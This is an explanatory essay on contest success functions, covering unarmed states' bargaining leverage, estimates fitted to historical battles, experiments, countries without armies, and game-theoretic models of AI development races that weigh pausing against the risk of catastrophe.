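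Expecting an equal split also weakens the motive to arm, because arms affect the division of only 80 of the 100 units. For a fixed prize of 100 under the ratio form with m = 1, each state spends 20 instead of 25. Under the logistic form with k = 0.04, neither state arms for a prize of up to 125, compared with 100 without bargaining. If shares equal the chances of winning, however, the states arm as much as they would for a war. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang, 2012) studies how military technology affects whether countries prefer to settle or fight.

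### What can an unarmed state withhold?

If A has no army, someone or something else has to make B lose something by going to war. A's people might flee, burn their crops or sabotage the railways. If they would keep working as before under B, B could take all 100 units without a fight, and A would have nothing to bargain with. A's threat must also be believable. People may be willing to burn their harvest if they expect to lose it anyway, but may not be if they need part of it to survive the winter.

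Damage to the prize helps A more than damage to A itself. Fearon (1995) gives an example in *Rationalist Explanations for War* in which two sides can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it. With even chances, each expects $30 from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30. Now suppose that one side is unarmed and certain to lose. War would give the stronger side $80 and leave the weaker side $20 worse off. Peace saves $40, but an equal split of the saving gives the weaker side −$20 + $20, or nothing, as it would whenever war costs both sides the same. If war would cost the weaker side $30 instead, it would have to pay $5 in tribute under the same rule.

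The same cost of war is more likely to deter the stronger side from fighting over a barren island than over an oilfield, because the island is worth less. Some parts of a territory may also cost more to seize than they are worth. Suppose A is unarmed and has ten districts worth 10 each, and B would have to spend 1 to occupy the first, 3 to occupy the second, and so on up to 19 for the tenth. B would invade only the first five, spending 25 to take districts worth 50, for a net gain of 25. A would keep the other five, also worth 50. By negotiating, the two states can save the 25 that B would spend, and splitting this saving equally gives A 62.5 and B 37.5.

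A's share is so large because it would keep half the territory even without an agreement. If better surveillance or transport halved the cost of every occupation, B could profitably take all ten districts at a total cost of 50. An agreement would save that 50, and if the two sides split the saving equally, A would get only 25. Technology that makes land easier to occupy can therefore greatly reduce an unarmed state's share, even if its rival acquires no more weapons.

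B may also need the cooperation of A's people. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's example, a conqueror is left with land but too few workers, so peace can be worthwhile even when war destroys nothing. Suppose output is the square root of land times workers, and the two states together have 100 units of land and 100 workers, 50 of whom are A's. If A's workers stay and farm the land, output is 100. If they leave after B conquers the land, B produces 70.7 with its own workers. The cooperation of A's workers therefore adds 29.3, and an equal split of that gain gives A 14.6.

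This depends on B being unable to force A's workers to stay. Garfinkel and Skaperdas observe that for much of history kings, lords and warriors lived off their power to coerce rather than their own productivity. Forced labour works better when the work is easy to supervise, and a conqueror can count sacks of grain more easily than it can judge whether an engineer is doing her best.

A state can also produce something that its rival cannot seize. In another of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, two equal states can make either butter, which they must produce together and which either may try to seize, or margarine, which is inferior but secure. Suppose each could make 100 units of butter or 60 of margarine. If they make butter, then under the ratio form with m = 1 each puts half its resources into arms and ends up with 50. Both therefore do better by making margarine and staying unarmed, which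 leaves each with 60 instead of the 100 it could have had if butter had been secure.

Even an unarmed state with leverage can misjudge how much it has. Suppose A can make one final demand, and war would cost B either 10 or 30, with equal probability. B always accepts a demand of 10. A demand of 30 carries a 50 percent risk of war but gets A 15 on average, so A does better by demanding 30. If B's costs are low, B would like to say so, but A has no reason to believe it because B would say the same if its costs were high. Fearon considers this combination of private information and a motive to mislead one of the two main reasons why rational states go to war. He also suggests that small nations such as the Finns or the Chechens might fight a war they expect to lose to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue.

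### Will the stronger state keep the bargain?

Fearon's other reason for war is that states cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. B could promise A 10 units a year and demand them back the following year, since no court would stop it. But if breaking the agreement would still start a war that destroyed 20 percent of everything, B would have the same reason to leave A its 10 units as it had at the start, so A would not have to trust B's good intentions.

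But the damage from a war may not last. In the example above, war destroys a fifth of output every year. Suppose instead that it destroys 20 units once, after which B has the full 100 every year. If both states value next year's output at 90 percent of this year's, a permanent income of 100 a year is worth 1,000 today. Avoiding the war then saves only 2 percent of that, and splitting the saving equally gives A a one-off 10, or about 1 unit a year. Powell notes that a one-off loss from fighting becomes negligible compared with the prize as states become more patient. To gain much by bargaining, an unarmed state therefore needs to be able to cause lasting damage, or to withhold something that its rival will continue to need.

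A concession can also weaken a state in later negotiations. If A lets B take over its railways and this cuts the damage B would suffer in a war from 20 percent to 5, A's share under an equal split falls from 10 percent to 2.5. B may sincerely promise not to use its new advantage, but it will have a strong incentive to break that promise once it controls the railways.

States that still have some arms face the same problem when they consider disarming. Suppose annual output is 100, war would permanently destroy 20 percent of it, and A has a 35 percent chance of winning. By fighting now, A would get 28 a year on average. If its chance later fell to 5 percent, B could get 76 a year by fighting, so A could hope for at most 24 from a settlement. If A is patient, it would therefore rather fight now. If its chance fell only to 15 percent, B could get 68 by fighting and A could hope for as much as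 32, so the states could settle. Under Powell's condition, the limit is a fall of d/(1 − d) in A's chance of winning, where d is the fraction of output that war destroys. In this example, the limit is 25 percentage points.

Smaller losses can add up without causing a war. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that also affects their military strength. If each small piece of land only slightly changes the odds of winning a war, the stronger state keeps making demands that leave the weaker one just willing to give way. The weaker state keeps losing territory without ever having a good moment to fight. War becomes possible when a single piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. If war destroys 20 percent of output, Powell finds that control of the pass would have to shift the odds by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. He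 considers a change that large less plausible.

Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns did not trust him to stop there, and the dispute led to the Winter War. A stronger state that wants an agreement may have to give up some of its advantages. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did.

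A stronger state may also want to eliminate a rival to avoid having to keep arming against it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show this with two equally strong states that meet twice, where the winner of a war in the first period faces no opponent in the second. If both periods matter equally and m = 1, the states settle only if war would destroy at least a fifth of the prize. Otherwise the chance to save on future arms makes war worthwhile. President Eisenhower similarly worried, in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state that Powell quotes, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship.

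If a state is sure to remain unarmed, its rival does not need an expensive army to hold it off, and so has no reason to attack to avoid that expense. But if the rival suspects that the state will arm later, it may prefer to attack while the state is still defenceless.

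## What do battles and experiments show?

The ratio form and the logistic form differ most in what they predict for a side with no arms, and such a side seldom fights a battle. But historians have recorded many battles between armies of unequal size. An economist can fit both forms to those records, see which predicts the winners better, and then work out what that form implies for a side with no arms.

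### One formula for both forms

Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, built a formula that turns into either form depending on the value of one number, ρ (rho):

p1 = f(x1) / (f(x1) + f(x2)), where f(x) = exp(k·x^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ))

When ρ is 0, f(x) is exp(kx), which gives the logistic form. As ρ approaches 1, p1 approaches the ratio form with m equal to k.

To see what ρ means, suppose A has 20,000 soldiers, B has 10,000, and B recruits one more. To keep its chance of winning the same, A has to recruit (x1/x2)^ρ more, or 2^ρ here. That is one soldier under the logistic form, two under the ratio form, and about 1.4 when ρ is 0.5. Hwang calls ρ the elasticity of augmentation. If A's army grows by 1 percent relative to B's, the number of soldiers A needs to match each of B's recruits grows by ρ percent.

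An unarmed A keeps something only if ρ is below 1. In that case x^(1−ρ) is 0 when x is 0, so f(0) is 1 and A keeps 1 / (1 + f(x2)), which is always above 0. If ρ is above 1, the exponent in f falls towards minus infinity as A's army shrinks towards 0, so f(0) is 0 and A loses everything. A also keeps nothing under the ratio form, where ρ is exactly 1.

Peace requires stricter conditions than those that let an unarmed state keep a residual share. If ρ is between 0 and 1, a state that doesn't arm keeps something. But for any ρ above 0, the first few soldiers raise a state's chance of winning so steeply that they are always worth their cost against an unarmed opponent. Two unarmed states would therefore both start to arm, though their armies may be tiny. When k·V/4 is below 1 and certain other conditions hold, each side's equilibrium effort in Hwang's formula is (k·V/4)^(1/ρ). For a prize of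 90 billion dollars and k = 0.04, each side spends 0.9 billion dollars when ρ is close to 1 and 0.35 billion when ρ is 0.1.

### Fitting the formula to battles

Hwang took 315 European battles from a military encyclopedia that Gaston Bodart published in 1908. The label "seventeenth-century" is loose, since 108 of the battles are from the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701. Another 64 are from the Thirty Years' War. Hwang measured effort by the number of men in each army, which ranged from 1,000 to 260,000 and averaged 21,035.

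Each battle entered the data as either a win for one side or a loss for the other, chosen at random. Hwang then estimated the chance of winning from the sizes of the two armies, adjusting for which armies fought and in which war, because some armies were better than others of the same size.

| Form | Decisiveness (standard error) | ρ (standard error) | Outcomes predicted correctly | Log-likelihood |
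|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | k = 0.0000198 (0.0000093) | 0 (fixed) | 206 of 315 | −200.8 |
| Ratio | m = 0.70 (0.12) | 1 (fixed) | 213 of 315 | −188.2 |
| Hwang's formula | k = 2.28 | 1.125 (0.216) | 212 of 315 | −188.1 |

The log-likelihood measures how probable the recorded outcomes are under each fitted formula, and a figure closer to zero is better. The gap of 12.6 between the first two rows means that these outcomes are about 300,000 times as probable under the ratio form as under the logistic form, but the ratio form predicts only seven more battles correctly. A coin toss would get about 157 right, so neither form predicts battles especially well.

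The logistic form probably does worse because no single k suits both small and large forces, and Hwang's regression fitted one k to battles of a few thousand men and battles of a hundred thousand.

Hwang's estimate of ρ is 1.125, which implies that an unarmed army gets nothing. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 1.55, so it also includes values below 1, at which an unarmed army would keep something. The ratio form's value of 1 is well inside the interval, and the logistic form's value of 0 is far outside it. The battles therefore give good evidence against the plain logistic form but almost none about whether ρ is above or below 1.

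Other versions of the estimate do not change this result much. Counting every battle twice, once from each side, gives 1.117. Using only the 184 battles between eight major armies gives 1.279, with a standard error of 0.340. When Hwang leaves out the seven battles with armies of more than 100,000 men, the estimate is 1.0003, with a standard error of 0.00003. That tiny standard error is almost certainly a quirk of the method rather than proof that ρ is above 1. The regression estimates ρ together with the coefficient k/(1−ρ), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1, and the usual standard error badly understates the uncertainty there.

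Hwang also fitted the ratio form to 188 engagements from the Second World War and found an m of 3.42, with a standard error of 0.68. At that value, an army with twice its opponent's strength would win 91 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent at the m of 0.70 from the older battles. Hwang concludes that the large advantage of being slightly stronger than the enemy, which Hirshleifer took to be typical of war, appears only in the later data.

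The two samples measure strength differently, however. For the Second World War, Hwang had a ratio of "combat power", an index by the military historian T. N. Dupuy that accounts for weapons and conditions as well as numbers. Hwang had only headcounts for the older battles. If 20,000 hungry recruits are no stronger than 10,000 veterans, the larger army will often lose, and headcount will seem to matter little even if strength decides nearly everything. This may explain some of the difference between 0.70 and 3.42.

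The later sample also contains only ratios, so Hwang could not fit the logistic form, which needs the difference in strength. Hwang's 2012 article estimates the elasticity from both sets of battles, but the figures here come from the 2009 dissertation.

### From a small army to none

No army in the older sample had fewer than 1,000 men, so any figure for an unarmed side is an extrapolation. The next table shows how a smaller army's chance of winning against 21,000 men changes across several values of ρ within the confidence interval. Each row uses the value of k at which adding one soldier to one of two armies of 21,000 has the same effect as in Hwang's fitted ratio form.

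| ρ | 10,000 men | 1,000 men | No men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 38.5% | 19.7% | 8.7% |
| 0.9 | 37.7% | 13.6% | 0.09% |
| 1 (ratio form) | 37.2% | 10.5% | 0 |
| 1.125 | 36.7% | 6.9% | 0 |
| 1.55 | 34.4% | 0.4% | 0 |

An army of 10,000 has nearly the same chance of winning in every row of the table. Telling a ρ of 0.7 from a ρ of 1 would require data from more than 5,000 battles involving such armies. About 50 battles of 1,000 men against 21,000 would also be enough, but commanders seldom accept battle at those odds. In Hwang's Second World War sample, no side had more than about 7.5 times its opponent's combat power.

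When ρ is 0.9, an unarmed side wins only about one battle in 1,100. For most purposes, it therefore matters whether ρ is as low as 0.7 or 0.8, not just whether it is below 1.

The logistic form fitted to the same battles gives an unarmed side about a 40 percent chance against 21,000 men. Even at the upper end of the 95 percent interval for k, the chance is still 31 percent. Neither figure is believable for a real battle. They are this high because the k that best fits large armies is so small that the first 21,000 soldiers barely change the predicted chance of winning.

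Evidence about how a battle unfolds bears more directly on what happens when a party invests nothing. In one version of Lanchester's equations, known as the square law, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemy soldiers still fighting. Hwang cites studies by Engel (1954) and Samz (1972) that verified the law with combat data from Iwo Jima. If A has no soldiers, the law implies that B loses nobody, so B is certain to win the battle. This supports the ratio form's result for a pitched battle, where killing decides the outcome. The law leaves out everything else that might stop B, such as disease, winter or a change of government at home.

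### Why more battles may not settle it

Jia and Skaperdas note that few researchers have estimated contest success functions for war, partly because data on battles are scarce. Estimation is also difficult because a contest success function gives only probabilities, as Jia and colleagues point out, whereas a factory's output can be counted. A historian sees only who won a battle, so if the weaker army won, its chance of winning could have been 5 percent or 45 percent.

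Dupuy's institute compiled HERO, one of the two main data sets, which covers battles over nearly four centuries. It records numbers of men, artillery units, tanks and air sorties. Military historians also graded morale, leadership, intelligence and other factors from written sources. These grades can capture differences in quality, such as the German advantage that Dupuy found in the Second World War. But a historian who knows who won may well grade the winner's leadership higher, and then leadership will seem to explain the victory.

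Rotte and Schmidt (2003), in *On the production of victory*, treated success in battles from 1600 to 1973 as the output of a production process whose inputs include superior numbers and non-material factors. Stephen Biddle went further in *Military Power* (2004) and argued that doctrine and tactics largely determine the result of modern wars, so that superior numbers sometimes hardly matter. If Biddle is right, a state that spends little but trains well could do much better than its budget suggests, though it would still need some soldiers to train.

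The size of an army also depends on what its commander expects. If generals with poor troops always brought enough extra men to make the fight even, large armies would win half their battles, and numbers would seem to make no difference. Small armies may also fight only when they hold a hilltop or a fortress, which makes numbers look less decisive than they are. Economists call this problem endogeneity, and Jia and Skaperdas discuss it as one of the main problems in estimating these functions. They also warn of structural breaks. If tanks made battles more decisive than muskets had, a single value of m for all the years since 1600 would be wrong for both periods.

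HERO also covers battles rather than wars. Its battalion-level engagements usually lasted a day at most, and the loser of such an engagement can often fight again. Suppose one side has a two-to-one advantage and wins each battle 62 percent of the time, as in Hwang's older sample. If the first side to win four battles wins the war, the stronger side wins the war 75 percent of the time, which is what the ratio form gives with m at about 1.6. A long war can therefore be much more decisive than any of its battles. But the loser of a war often keeps part of its territory, which records of battlefield victories don't show.

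The other main data set, the Correlates of War project, covers whole wars, both interstate and civil, but it counts an interstate conflict as a war only if at least 1,000 combatants die. When an unarmed state gives in at once, nobody dies, so the data leave out the case and anything the state kept by giving in.

Arms can also protect a party by preventing a war. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) revisits the theory of critical deterrence, which holds that military spending may reduce the risk of conflict by raising its expected cost. Suppose that B wants a territory worth 100, and that conquering it would cost B 20 if A were unarmed. B then gains 80 by invading. If A's arms cut B's chance of winning to 70 percent and raise its costs to 75, B expects to lose 5 and doesn't invade. A keeps the whole territory, although the contest success function gives it only a 30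 percent chance of winning a war. An economist who studies only the battles that took place will miss the arms that did the most good, and so will underestimate what A gives up by spending nothing.

### Contests in the laboratory

An experimenter chooses the contest success function and explains it to the subjects. Experiments can therefore show whether people who know the rule arm and disarm as the theory predicts, but not which form real wars follow.

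In *On the Escalation and De-escalation of Conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos, Reuben and colleagues, 2014), subjects divided their resources between producing and fighting over the output, much as in the model of arms and output described earlier. In one version, the loser could destroy resources before the winner took them. When subjects met only once, this option could reduce the effort they put into fighting and leave them better off overall. The result fits the argument that an unarmed party gains leverage from being able to spoil the prize.

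When the same subjects met repeatedly, they fought considerably less, because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after much early conflict. To reach peace, players first had to make themselves vulnerable and refrain from taking a defeated opponent's resources. These groups disarmed because they had reason to expect restraint from each other, not because the rule guaranteed an unarmed player something, since the ratio form rules out peace in a single contest.

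The logistic form allows a cleaner test, because it permits peace in a single contest if the prize is worth no more than 4/k. With k = 0.04 and a prize of 80, two subjects who care only about money should both spend nothing. A subject who spends 10 against an opponent who spends nothing raises their chance of winning from 50 to 59.9 percent. That gain is worth 7.9 on average, so they lose 2.1 overall. Many subjects might not notice such a small loss.

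Cason, Masters and Sheremeta found in their experiment that some people also enjoy winning. Suppose that a subject would pay 25 for the pleasure of beating an opponent. The prize of 80 is then worth 105 to them, which is above the limit of 100, and their best response to an unarmed opponent is to spend about 11. If subjects in such a contest did not disarm, the experimenter would need to find out how much they enjoyed winning before rejecting the theory. Similarly, a political leader who expects a military victory to win them the next election may value territory at more than it is worth.

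A laboratory subject who spends nothing risks only a few dollars. The case for arming in an actual dispute depends partly on the much greater harm of losing a country, which no experiment can reproduce.

### Countries without armies

Costa Rica abolished its army in December 1948, after a short civil war, and its 1949 constitution forbids a standing army. It has remained independent since. At first sight this is strong evidence against the ratio form, under which an unarmed Costa Rica would keep nothing against any neighbour with a few soldiers.

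But Costa Rica has not had to rely on its own arms. Within days of the abolition, armed exiles crossed the border from Nicaragua. Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States under the Rio Treaty, a 1947 defence pact whose members treat an attack on one American state as an attack on all. When another force invaded from Nicaragua in 1955, the organisation intervened again, and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each.

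A guarantee of this kind can give an abstainer a large share under either form. Suppose A has no arms, its neighbour has arms worth 25, and an ally with arms worth 100 would come to A's defence half the time. Under the ratio form with m = 1, A has an 80 percent chance of keeping its territory if the ally comes and no chance if it does not, or 40 percent overall. If the neighbour expects the ally to come, it may not attack at all. Both forms would therefore predict Costa Rica's survival, so it cannot help an economist choose between them.

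Costa Rica has also been able to use a court. In 2010, Nicaraguan troops moved into disputed wetland near the mouth of the San Juan River. Costa Rica took the case to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2015 that the land belonged to Costa Rica. A contest success function describes what happens when no authority can settle a dispute, but the court settled this one.

Countries without armies are also a selected group. A government that expects an invasion is unlikely to abolish its army, so these countries tend to be ones that already faced little danger, perhaps because they have friendly neighbours or little worth fighting over. Even if all of them kept all their territory, that would not show that a threatened state could safely go without an army.

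Iceland comes closer to a true test, because a foreign army did arrive. Iceland had no army when British troops landed in May 1940, and they met no resistance. Its government protested against the breach of its neutrality, and Britain promised to pay compensation, stay out of Iceland's domestic affairs and leave when the war was over. Iceland temporarily lost control of its harbours and foreign policy but kept its own government. That is a considerable residual share for a country that had spent nothing on arms. But Britain mainly wanted to prevent Germany from taking the island. A rival that wanted to keep Iceland's land or fishing grounds permanently would have had no reason to offer such terms.

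## What do models of an AI race say about stopping alone?

A state that gives up its arms risks losing territory to a rival. A state or company that drops out of a race to build advanced AI risks a similar loss. Its rival may also lose control of the AI, and the catastrophe would harm everyone, including those who had stopped. Researchers who model AI races therefore combine a contest with a shared risk of catastrophe. In their models, the case for stopping alone depends on the stopper's remaining chance of winning and on whether stopping makes a catastrophe less likely.

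The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1 and as much as the winner if W is 0. C is the harm from losing control of AI, in the same units, so a C of 5 means that a catastrophe is as bad as five safe wins are good.

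A party with no chance of winning may still get something, because the loser receives 1 − W if its rival wins safely. If W is 0.7, the loser receives 0.3, perhaps because the benefits of the technology spread.

### The best performer always wins

Most later models start from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). Each team in their model has a capability, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes as how quickly the team could develop the technology without safety precautions. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus s, because precautions take time. The team with the highest performance always wins, and its AI causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. A catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone, so when W is 1, a catastrophe is no worse for a team than losing.

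Suppose that A and B are equally capable and know it. If both choose the same level of safety, either can guarantee a win by being slightly less careful, and the other then has the same reason to cut its own safety. Both end up with no safety, and catastrophe is certain. A lead in capability makes the race less dangerous. If A is ahead by 0.3, B can win only by setting its safety 0.3 below A's, which is worthwhile only if A's safety is above 0.3/W. A can therefore keep its safety at 0.3 when W is 1, and at 0.6 when W is 0.5.

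The teams in this model choose at the same time, but its payoffs also imply what would happen if A could commit first. Suppose A and B are equally capable, and B believes A's promise of full safety. A is then sure to lose, but B can win with only the smallest cut in safety, so B's AI is almost perfectly safe. If W is 0.5, A gets about 0.5 instead of the 0 it would get from the race. If W is 1, A gets nothing either way.

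Naudé and Dimitri (2020) treat the race as an all-pay contest, in which a team that invests nothing cannot win and a team with little hope of outspending the leaders does best to stay out. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) report in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that Naudé and Dimitri found that taxes and public procurement could encourage cooperation between teams and reduce the risk.

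### Luck in research

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager object that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume perfect knowledge of the research process. Research involves luck, so a less capable team may make the discovery first. They still measure performance as capability minus safety, but use it in a logistic contest success function. If two equally capable states choose safety levels of 1 and 0, the state that chose 1 wins 27 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 0.005 percent when it is 10.

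In these models, more decisive races are usually more dangerous. For example, when two states know they are equally capable and W is 1, each chooses a safety of 2/k in equilibrium, where k is decisiveness and is at least 2, so safety falls as decisiveness rises. At k = 10, safety is 0.2, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent, and each state wins safely 10 percent of the time.

Suppose A commits to full safety. If B kept its safety at 0.2, A's chance of winning would fall to 0.03 percent. But B no longer needs to take such large risks to stay ahead, and its best response is to raise its safety to about 0.80. A then wins 12 percent of the time, always safely, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 17 percent. A does slightly better than in the race, even though it usually loses and the loser gets nothing.

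This calculation assumes that B can see A's commitment and trusts it. Emery-Xu and colleagues' own analysis concerns what states know about each other's capabilities. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety drastically to win when they learn that they are close. The first effect is usually larger, so a race is less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless decisiveness is high.

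### Pausing while a rival races

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use the logistic form to work out when a state would gain by imposing a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

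Two states each choose whether to race or pause. The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead over the other state, and combines computing power, research progress and the size of the economy. The uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. If both states follow the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

This is the logistic form with capability in place of effort and 1/σ in place of k. The safety level s is the probability that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a win by a racing state carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control.

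Racing also brings a gain in speed worth 1 − s, so a state that pauses while its rival races falls a further 0.15 behind. If the two were level to begin with and σ is 0.1, the state that pauses wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(0.15/0.1)) = 1 / 5.48 = 18 percent

Suppose that W is 1. If both states race, A wins half the time and there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe whoever wins, so A's expected payoff is

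0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15·C = 0.425 − 0.15·C

If A pauses alone, it wins 18.2 percent of the time, always safely. B wins the other 81.8 percent, and its AI causes a catastrophe in 15 percent of those cases, or 12.3 percent overall. A's expected payoff is now

0.182 − 0.123·C

Pausing therefore reduces A's expected winnings by 0.243 and the probability of catastrophe by 2.74 percentage points. It is worth doing if C is at least 0.243/0.0274, or about 8.9. The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to other cases.

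| A's position | σ | W | A's chance if it pauses alone | Lowest C at which pausing alone pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with B | 0.05 | 1 | 4.7% | 53 |
| Level with B | 0.1 | 1 | 18% | 8.9 |
| Level with B | 0.2 | 1 | 32% | 2.2 |
| Level with B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18% | 5.9 |
| 0.2 ahead | 0.1 | 1 | 62% | 1.4 |
| 0.2 behind | 0.1 | 1 | 2.9% | 16.4 |

Halving σ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the required C sixfold, and nobody knows σ for a technology that does not yet exist. Anyone who concludes that pausing alone is in a state's interest therefore needs to estimate both σ and C.

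A will pause at a lower C if B also pauses. When the states are level, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to pause only if the other does, a situation that Roussel and colleagues call Trust. Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does. If A is 0.2 ahead, there is also a range of C, from about 1.4 to 3.6, in which A pauses and B races to catch up, which they call Subversion.

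### How much has a pauser given up?

A state that pauses in this model keeps all the capability it has built up, as a state that stops arming keeps its old weapons. It trails a racing rival only by the 0.15 it loses by taking precautions. When both states pause, one of them still wins the race, safely, so pausing resembles slow and careful development more than a complete stop. The 18 percent is therefore not the share left to a party that invests nothing.

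If a full stop put A 0.5 behind rather than 0.15, A's chance of winning at σ = 0.1 would fall from 18 percent to 0.7 percent. Pausing alone would then benefit A only if C were above about 417.

The result also depends on how Roussel and colleagues scale capability. If capability is the logarithm of resources, their formula becomes the ratio form applied to resources, with m = 1/σ, so a state with no resources would have no chance. Falling 0.15 behind in capability is then like losing about 14 percent of one's resources.

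In the model, the safety level determines both the risk of catastrophe and how much speed a state gains by racing. Oddly, this means that lowering the risk from 15 percent to 5 percent strengthens the case for pausing. The required C falls from 8.9 to 5.2 because racing also gains less speed. If the gain in speed stayed at 0.15 while the risk fell to 5 percent, the required C would rise to about 32. The result therefore depends on an assumption about how much speed a state gains for each unit of risk, which is an empirical question.

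Roussel and colleagues describe the parameter σ as uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. But in their formula the two states' chances of success always add up to 1, so raising σ only makes the race more like a coin toss between them. A model with a draw would also include the possibility that neither succeeds.

### A pauser with no chance of winning

Roussel and colleagues do not consider a pauser with no chance at all, but the answer follows from their payoffs. If A pauses and B is certain to win, A gets

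s(1 − W) − (1 − s)·C

If both race and A's chance of winning is P, A gets

s·P + s(1 − P)(1 − W) − (1 − s)·C

The last term is the same in both cases, so C drops out of the comparison. Pausing is at least as good as racing only if

0 ≥ s·W·P

Pausing alone leaves A worse off for every W above 0, however large C is, as long as A would have some chance of winning the race. A bears the same risk of catastrophe if it pauses, because B still builds its AI, so pausing only gives up A's chance of winning. With s = 0.85, W = 1 and evenly matched states, pausing lowers A's expected payoff by 0.425, whether a catastrophe is as bad as one safe win is good or a million times worse.

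If pausing leaves A even a small chance of winning, a large enough C can again make pausing the better choice. C has to be at least about 277 if that chance is 1 percent and about 2,800 if it is 0.1 percent, and the required value grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Someone who thinks human extinction is many thousands of times worse than winning is good would therefore pause if A's chance were 0.1 percent but race if it were zero. Hwang's battles could not be used to distinguish between such small chances for an unarmed side, and no AI race has finished to provide data. When C is that large, a case for stopping alone should therefore not rest on the pauser's own chance of winning.

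Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a similar conclusion with the ratio form. Each player chooses how few restrictions to place on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the ratio form converts the players' strengths into their chances of winning. The probability of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If A cuts its strength to half of B's, A's chance of winning falls, but the danger stays at the level set by B's restrictions. A player with tighter restrictions than its rival therefore always gains by loosening them.

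In Polborn's model, all players choose the same restrictions in any equilibrium without randomising, and the worst case, in which nobody imposes any, is always an equilibrium. But fear of catastrophe discourages players from loosening their restrictions further than the others do. Suppose that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good and that each loosening of restrictions adds the same amount of risk. In the safest equilibrium for two players, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7 percent probability of catastrophe when m is 3 and 42 percent when m is 30. With ten players and m = 30, the probability is 21 percent, because a small lead is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

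In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the prospect of a larger catastrophe also does not deter players from racing. They all face the same risk term, so it cancels when a player compares deploying its AI now with waiting.

### What if the loser's AI is dangerous too?

C cancels only because Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state wins, so only the winner's safety matters. They acknowledge that a losing state might still build its own superintelligence. If every racing state eventually does so, and each system carries an independent 15 percent risk, two racers create a total risk of 27.75 percent, which A can lower to 15 percent by stopping. With level states and W at 1, stopping is worthwhile for A once C reaches about 2.8, even if A then has no chance of winning.

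The two assumptions suit different kinds of danger. If the first superintelligence quickly takes control of everything or prevents others from appearing, only the winner's safety counts. If several companies can each release a system that escapes human control, every developer that stops reduces the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the eventual loser also affects safety. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's, because each state then bears less of the responsibility for the outcome.

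Neither the model by Roussel and colleagues nor Polborn's main model counts the money a party saves by stopping. In the contests over territory, that saving was the only reason to invest nothing. In the zero-chance case, if racing cost A at least 0.425 of the value of a safe win, A would do at least as well by stopping, whatever the value of C. Polborn expects that if strength were costly to acquire, players who valued winning much less than the others might choose to stay behind.

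### Would the rival slow down?

C also cancels because B's safety stays at 0.85 after A stops. But if A has no chance of winning, B no longer gains anything by taking risks. B can develop its AI at full safety and still win, so it would slow down if it cared only about the prize and the catastrophe. An abstainer's weakness under the ratio form may therefore make the abstainer safer. Suppose B raised its safety from 0.85 to 0.95 in response. With W at 1, A would then gain by stopping if C were at least 4.25, although A would never win.

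B may also hurry because it is racing a third party, wants the profits sooner, or does not believe that A has stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, stopping would reduce the danger more than it does in a model where the rival's behaviour is fixed.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the probability of a catastrophe. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, according to an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026). This can leave every firm better off.

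Without such a commitment, firms may race even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms race despite the negative expected value once their number passes a critical level, and that more firms make the race more dangerous. In Polborn's earlier model, two players were the worst case. The results differ partly because, in the newer model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed, while in the earlier one the danger depends only on the most reckless player's choice.

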